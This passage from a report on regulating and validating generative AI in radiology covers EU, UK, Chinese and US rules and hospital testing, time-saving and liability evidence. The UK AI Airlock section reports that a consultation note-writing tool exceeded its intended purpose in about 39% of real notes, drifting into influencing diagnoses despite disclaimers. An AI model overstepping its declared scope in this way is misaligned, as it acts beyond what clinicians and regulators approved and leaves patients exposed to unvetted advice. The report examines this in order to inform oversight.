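That revision began with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would also amend Annex I of the AI Act. In June 2026, the Council of the European Union's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), recorded that several member states supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices. Health ministers agreed their position on the revision on 8 December, according to *MDR-Reform*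 by the industry association Pharma Deutschland. Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, after which Parliament and the Council have to agree on a text. Manufacturers know when the high-risk rules take effect, but some of the duties could still be removed.

### Building a chest X-ray device on a closed general model

Suppose a company fine-tunes a closed general model through its developer's API to build a product that detects collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays and alerts a radiologist. The product is in Class IIa or higher, so it is also high-risk. The company sells it under its own name and is responsible for all of it, including the parts the company didn't build.

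Fine-tuning is unlikely to make the company a developer of general-purpose models in the eyes of the law. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that normally happens only if the company uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the company doesn't know that figure, it uses a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The earlier budget example, with four billion parameters and 30 million tokens, needs

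$$6NT=6\times(4\times10^{9})\times(3\times10^{7})\approx7\times10^{17}$$

operations per run. The threshold is about 46,000 times higher.

Article 53 entitles the company to information about the model, and Annex XII lists the minimum:

| What the company needs | Can it get this from the model's developer? |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, design, number of parameters, and input and output formats | Yes, under Annex XII |
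| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated them | Yes, but in general terms, and the developer can protect trade secrets |
| A summary of the training content | Yes, the developer has to publish one |
| The full technical file, with test results | No, only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can demand it |
| Known failures, access for testing and warning of updates | Mainly by agreement |
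| Confirmation that its test X-rays were not in the training data | No specific right |

The company must produce everything else itself, including a risk analysis, clinical evidence, a description of its fine-tuning and test data, instructions for users, and a plan for monitoring the device on the market. Its technical file must also explain how it used and modified the other company's model.

Article 25 will give the company more leverage by requiring a written agreement in which the model's supplier and the device's manufacturer specify the information, technical access and help the manufacturer needs to comply. The omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, which under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 25 is one of the high-risk rules, which start in August 2028 for medical devices. Until then, the company has to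 negotiate without it, and a frontier developer can refuse to supply medical customers.

The company would be in a weaker position if it turned the developer's finished chatbot into a device. The developer would normally have to share documentation and known failures, but not if it had clearly specified that nobody should change the chatbot into a high-risk system.

The biggest gap appears when the notified body reviews the product. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, it can demand full access to the training, validation and test data where its work requires it. As a last resort, it can also ask for the trained model and its parameters. The company can hand over its own X-rays, but it has neither the general model's pretraining data nor its weights. The Act does not make clear whether the pretraining data count as the device's training data. If they do, the company can't show that they meet the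 Act's quality standards.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act gives notified bodies no right to see the model developer's full technical file. Reviewers could read the FDA's proposed master file, but the device manufacturer might not be able to.

The company's own tests can fill part of the gap. X-rays taken after the model's release can't have been in its training data, so testing on them avoids contamination. Results broken down by age, sex and scanner can reveal weaknesses even if the company can't trace their cause. A notified body may accept such evidence. The European approval of Prof Valmed, the search tool built on ChatGPT, is only a limited precedent, because it came before the high-risk rules applied to devices and the tool doesn't interpret X-rays.

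A suitable notified body could also be hard to find. The omnibus puts image-processing software in a different category from systems based on general-purpose models, and notified bodies need a designation for each category they assess. Bodies already approved under device law can assess AI devices in the meantime, but must apply for the new designation by January 2028.

The AI Act lets a manufacturer make changes without a new assessment if it described them in the original one. As in the US, this helps when the manufacturer retrains the model itself, but not when the model's developer changes it without notice.

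### Starting from an open-weight medical model

If the company uses MedGemma instead, it can keep using one version and give the notified body the weights. It still has to produce the same evidence about its own product, and it can't supply MedGemma's private training scans or the data Google used to train Gemma 3.

The company may be entitled to less documentation from Google than from the developer of a closed model. Article 53 exempts developers from supplying the Annex XII information if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, design and instructions for use. They must still publish the training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable general-purpose models.

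The exemption requires a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely, not just open weights. The Michigan brain-scan models would not qualify because their licence excludes commercial use. MedGemma's terms prohibit certain uses, so it is unclear whether it qualifies.

The exemption from the written agreement under Article 25 is narrower and does not cover general-purpose models. Google would owe the company an agreement even if MedGemma were fully open source, although the law doesn't explain how this should work when a company simply downloads a model. If MedGemma is too specialised to count as general-purpose, Article 53 doesn't apply to it, and a free and open-source licence would also remove the duty to make an agreement. A manufacturer could then have fewer rights to information about a medical model than about a general one, but be better able to test it.

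### What the UK learned from the AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Since 2024, it has run the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator examine how existing rules work for new products. Nearly a third of the 40 applications to the pilot involved generative AI, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and selected seven products from 51 applications.

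The most useful evidence on generative devices comes from tests of TORTUS, which listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes tests on real and simulated consultations. The software went beyond its intended purpose in about 39% of real notes without active safeguards, and in 20% with them. Disclaimers did not stop it from doing so. A tool meant only to document a consultation could, for example, start to influence the diagnosis.

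The size of the improvement is uncertain. One safeguard, designed to stop people manipulating the model, greatly reduced this problem in simulations but had no significant effect on real notes, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it. Another, which removed invented content, worked in both settings. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies in the programme also ran their own tests and analyses. But a company has little reason to exaggerate how often its product exceeds its purpose, so the 39% figure deserves attention.

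This result matters for imaging because software that drafts radiology reports could do the same. A manufacturer might get approval for a model that describes findings, and the model might then start recommending treatment. The manufacturer's evidence would cover only the descriptions.

TORTUS also had a precision of 0.989 in real use, so about one in 90 of the outputs it counted as correct was wrong. Workshop participants thought that doctors would check such a reliable product less carefully over time and miss more of the remaining errors. The MHRA therefore advises manufacturers to monitor human oversight instead of treating it as a fixed safeguard. Possible warning signs include doctors spending less time on each output or making fewer edits, although they may also make fewer edits because the software has improved.

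Companies in the programme reported that a product built on another developer's foundation model can change gradually, with no single update for the manufacturer to assess. Predetermined change control plans might help, but they are not yet formally part of UK device law. The MHRA recommended new guidance on these plans and on how manufacturers should define and maintain a product's intended purpose.

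The Airlock has so far led mainly to recommendations. In September 2025, the MHRA launched a National Commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare, which it planned to publish in 2026. The government is funding a third phase of the Airlock for three years from April 2026, and the MHRA announced a separate programme for mental health products on its *AI Airlock* page on 23 November. Manufacturers still work under regulations from 2002, which were written for devices that behave predictably and change only when the manufacturer changes them.

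### China's rules for devices built on large models

China has no single law for AI in healthcare, according to Chambers' legal guide *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026). The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) regulates AI software through its ordinary device rules. Devices in Classes II and III need registration before sale.

Under the NMPA's 2021 classification guidance, a device's class depends on what the software does and how well established its algorithm is in medicine. Software whose algorithm is new to medical use is Class III if it supports clinical decisions, for example by identifying lesions, and Class II if it only processes or measures data. For established algorithms, the regulator's existing catalogue determines the class. A chest X-ray product built on a new kind of foundation model would therefore probably be Class III, even if older software for the same task were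 not.

China's 2022 review guidelines also cover updates. Manufacturers must register major changes, which usually include changes to the algorithm's structure. Replacing one foundation model with another would almost certainly qualify. Retraining the same algorithm on more data counts as major only if its results on the same test set differ significantly from those at the last registration. Because results are compared with the last registration rather than the last update, a manufacturer can't avoid review by making a series of small changes.

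A significant improvement also counts as a major change, which could discourage manufacturers from releasing better versions. In a 2025 plan for advanced medical devices, which China Daily (2025) published in English, the regulator promised simpler registration for updates that improve performance without changing the core algorithm. This would help a manufacturer that retrains an open-weight model on more X-rays, but not one whose supplier replaces the model.

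The same plan promises guidelines or review criteria for large models and for AI that covers several diseases. Alibaba's RADAR, which checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions, illustrates why multi-disease AI needs them. A manufacturer could collect many cases of common conditions but very few of rare ones, and the regulator would have to decide how much evidence each condition needs. China has also issued its first national standard for AI medical devices, GB/T 47941.1-2026, according to the consultancy Cisema. It covers only terminology, so it doesn't specify how to test a large model.

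## What must a hospital do before and after it deploys one?

Approval shows that a device met a regulator's standard for its declared purpose, but not that it works on a particular hospital's scanners and patients. The hospital therefore has to test it on old cases, then on new ones without using its output in care, and keep testing after staff start to use it. These steps are the same for general and medical models. The work involved depends more on whether the hospital uses a closed model over the internet or runs an open-weight model on site.

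### Choosing a task and a place to run the model

A July 2026 review described by Scientist Live recommends limited tasks whose results a person can check, such as sorting scans by urgency or drafting reports. It also calls for a clear statement of which uses are prohibited, what minimum image quality is required and who reviews the output. A hospital using software to detect collapsed lungs, for example, might allow only adults' chest X-rays, exclude patients who have just had chest surgery, and require a radiologist to read every X-ray whether or not the software flags it.

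The hospital then has to decide where the model will run:

| | Closed model over the internet | Open-weight model on site |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | Leave the hospital, so a contract has to limit storage and reuse | Can stay on the hospital's network |
| Version | Fixed only if the provider offers this, and only until it withdraws the version | Fixed until the hospital replaces it |
| Logs | The hospital can save what it sends and receives | The hospital can also save the model's internal probabilities |
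| Hardware | The provider's | The hospital's own GPU |
| Staff | Someone to manage the contract and the connection | Engineers to install, secure and repair the system |

Running a model on site can be fairly simple. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes Janus-Pro-CXR, which runs on a separate computer on the hospital's local network. It receives the X-ray and a short patient history and returns a draft report, which the radiologist pastes into the reporting software. The process takes about three seconds. Pasting by hand avoids a complicated installation, but a tired radiologist could paste a draft into the wrong patient's report.

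### Testing candidates on old cases

A local test should check that the model uses the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a simple test using yes/no questions. The researchers replaced each X-ray with one that had the opposite answer, so a model that relied on the image should have changed its answer. Four systems kept about half of their originally correct answers, even though these were now wrong. Another answered "yes" whatever the image showed. A medical model that received only the text of the questions got 55.3% right, a higher score than two of the systems that also received the X-rays.

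A hospital should also ask each question more than once, because language models normally choose their words partly at random (sampling) and may answer the same question differently. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Open-Source Vision-Language Models on Diverse Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) turned sampling off to make its results repeatable. A hospital can do the same with a model it runs itself, but a closed service may not offer the setting.

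Closed models also tend to hide the internal probabilities that could indicate doubt, as *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) points out. The method in its title needs only the answers. The user asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. If all ten answers are "pneumonia", *H* is zero. If six are "pneumonia" and four are "heart failure", it is 0.67, and the hospital could send the case straight to a radiologist without a draft. Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

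### Running the chosen model silently

The next step is a silent trial, which the FDA calls a shadow deployment. The model reads new scans, but the treating doctors don't see its output. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project on such trials, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that a tool may work in one hospital but not in another. Her team's review found no formal guidelines for silent trials. It also found that hospitals run them in widely different ways and that some trials measured things of no clinical use.

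*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends checking results by patient group at this stage and testing with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants. In a British lung cancer project, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team used results from the silent run to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

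A silent trial can include too few cases of a rare condition to measure a model's sensitivity precisely. The best example comes from Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 US hospitals, which built its own small model, with about 211 million parameters, to draft X-ray reports. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, tested whether the drafts could also flag unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. In 11 weeks, the system screened 97,651 X-rays, of which 33 met the criteria. It flagged 24 of the 33, a sensitivity of 73%, but with so few cases the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.

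Radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain. The system raised its flags a median of 24 seconds after the scan, while radiologists alerted the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. Patients would save less time than that difference, because a radiologist would still have to check each flag. The researchers used the radiologists' reports as the correct answers, so the trial couldn't reveal a collapsed lung that both the radiologist and the model had missed.

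A silent trial of a closed model also requires the hospital to send scans outside before anyone knows whether the model is useful, and to pay for each scan. At 2–50 cents per scan, 97,651 scans would cost about $2,000–$49,000.

### Do radiologists save time?

Northwestern's silent trial covered only the alerts, and its radiologists were already using the drafts in routine care. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 reports written with a draft to the same number that the same radiologists had written earlier without one. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, and a control group who didn't use the model showed no change. The 29-second saving is uncertain, with a plausible range of 8 to 51 seconds.

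A Singapore study by Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, found a much larger time saving. Eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then read them again at least four weeks later with Lunit Insight CXR, a detection product whose findings they could accept into a report template. The median time fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. Because the unaided reading always came first, some of the saving may come from having seen the X-rays before. The study also reports that turnaround time fell by 91%, but it measured this from the start of the radiologist's reading session, so the figure doesn't show how much sooner patients got their results.

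The time savings come mostly from normal scans. In Singapore, the median reading time for X-rays that the software classed as normal fell to 12 seconds, while the saving on critical ones could be due to chance. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when it found nothing, but made no difference when there were findings (18.4 and 18.6 seconds). A hospital whose patients are mostly very ill will probably save less time than a screening clinic.

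AI drafts save little time if doctors feel they must check every word. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed only about 8% of the drafted text but didn't feel they had saved time, because they remained responsible for the whole report. The study had only 24 cases and did not involve imaging.

The trial of Janus-Pro-CXR is the closest test of an adapted general model, because the system is built on DeepSeek's Janus-Pro. Its developers randomly assigned 20 radiologists to work with or without its drafts, and a senior radiologist finalised every report. The preprint *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) reports that at least three of the expert judges preferred the AI-assisted report in 52.7% of cases. The figure was 30% when the judges compared the model's unedited drafts with radiologists' reports. The drafts were therefore more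 useful as a starting point than as finished reports.

### Do reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

The Northwestern results on accuracy are reassuring. Radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical quality. Corrections after signing were similarly rare, with 17 among the AI-assisted reports and 16 among the earlier ones, although these include only mistakes that somebody noticed. Sridharan and colleagues did not assess diagnostic accuracy, so their study can't show whether 12 seconds was long enough to read a normal X-ray properly.

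Neither study was designed to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough checking. The clearest evidence of it is still the randomised study described earlier, in which hospital clinicians' accuracy fell by 11 points when the AI was biased. In Singapore, radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings in 46.7% of cases, so they were not simply accepting its output, but they added a finding in only 3.1%. The software may have missed little, or radiologists may have found it easier to reject a false alarm than to notice something missing.

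A calculation shows how much the reviewer matters. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found critical errors in 4.6% of reports by the AI system MAIRA-X and 3.0% of reports by other radiologists. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors in the drafts and add none of their own, the final error rate is

$$4.6\%\times(1-c)$$

Reviewers would have to catch at least 35% of the critical errors to match reports written without AI. A hospital can estimate *c* by having a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing the draft. It can also record edits and rejections, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists among the evidence that human review produces, but edits alone don't show which errors reviewers accepted.

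### Silent updates

In a silent update, the provider of a closed model changes it without notice, and the hospital gets different answers from a service with the same name. Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, list unannounced changes and discontinuation as risks of relying on another company's model, and say that open models reduce these risks.

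Some providers let customers request a specific dated version, which developers call version pinning. Before the provider withdraws that version, the hospital should run it side by side with the new one. Even an open-weight model's results can change if engineers update the software that prepares the images.

It is unclear how often silent updates affect patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI after deployment, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models. But announced changes show that a new version can be better overall and still be worse at the task a hospital uses it for. The agentic version of Harrison.Rad 1.5 did better than the model alone on the company's mock exam but scored four points lower on multiple-choice questions, and MedGemma 1.5 was much slower than its predecessor on ECG questions.

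### How many test cases does it take to notice a decline?

Suppose a hospital keeps 200 X-rays with a confirmed collapsed lung and runs them through the model every week. At release, the model detects the collapsed lung in 180 of them (90%), and some weeks later in 170 (85%). If the hospital had used a different set of 200 X-rays each time, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Because it uses the same X-rays, it can focus on the ones where the model's answer changed.

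If the model now misses 14 cases that it used to find and finds four that it used to miss, the net loss is ten. If chance alone were equally likely to change an answer in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. A split of 20 to 10 gives the same net loss, but one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

If *a* is the share of cases the model loses and *b* the share it gains, the number of abnormal cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the decline is roughly

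$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{a+b}+0.84\sqrt{a+b-(a-b)^2}\right)^2}{(a-b)^2}$$

This table assumes that the model gains 2% of cases:

| Fall in sensitivity | Same X-rays each time | Different X-rays each time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 280 | 686 in each set |
| 90% to 80% | 108 | 199 in each set |

To test a model on a rare finding, the hospital has to take cases with that finding from its archive. At the rate in Northwestern's silent trial, collecting 280 cases of urgent, unexpected collapsed lung from new scans would take almost two years, even with 12 hospitals. The test set also needs normal X-rays, because a model that flagged every scan would have perfect sensitivity.

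A weekly test that treats any result with less than a 5% probability as a warning could give two or three false alarms a year, so the hospital should repeat the test before it stops using the model. With an open-weight model and no sampling, the same X-rays should give the same answers every week, so even one changed answer is a reason to check what has changed in the system.

A fixed test can't detect a change in the patients or the scanners, so the hospital needs to have radiologists regularly reread a sample of recent scans.

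### The end of the US model card rule

Since January 2025, US rules have required certified health-record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, such as a sepsis alert. These "model cards" cover who paid for the tool, what data its developers trained it on, how they validated it and how they will monitor it. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed to abolish the model cards and remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria.

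The final rule of 26 October 2026 removes only 14 certification criteria, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026), but it still abolishes the model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will also no longer have to show that they manage these tools' risks. Both changes take effect on 28 December.

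ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that producing them discouraged investment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) replies that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. This is a good reply because those staff need the information before a purchase, not during a patient's treatment. The essay advises hospitals to demand the 31 facts in their contracts and to ask for them again with every update.

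Software that reads scans still needs FDA authorisation, so the change matters more for tools such as sepsis alerts, many of which the FDA doesn't review. But the contract advice applies to imaging too. A vendor that builds on a closed model may be unable to describe the model's training data, and a hospital should find out whether it can before signing.

### Who answers for an error?

Suppose a radiologist signs a draft that misses a collapsed lung, a week after the model's developer made a silent update. Who would have to compensate the patient depends on national law and the contracts, but each party controlled a different part of what went wrong:

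- The radiologist had the X-ray and signed the report.
- The hospital decided how much time radiologists had for each scan, and whether to run regular tests.
- The device manufacturer chose the model and, in the US, remains responsible for the authorised device even when another company changes that model.
- The model's developer made the change, and may or may not have promised to give notice.

NYU ethicist Kellie Owens holds vendors responsible for keeping their products working well. She told MedTech Dive that hospitals should vet AI tools and use them responsibly. A hospital has no such vendor when it builds its own tool, as Northwestern did, or asks a general chatbot to read scans, so it takes on the vendor's responsibility as well as its own.

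The hospital needs to log the scan, the draft, the radiologist's edits, any warnings and the model version so that it can establish what happened. A US government pilot outside imaging shows the value of recording both the AI's decision and the human's. According to Nonalgorithmic, AI in Texas approved 62% of requests for Medicare to cover a treatment, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The final decisions alone would not have shown that the clinicians overruled more than half of the AI's refusals.
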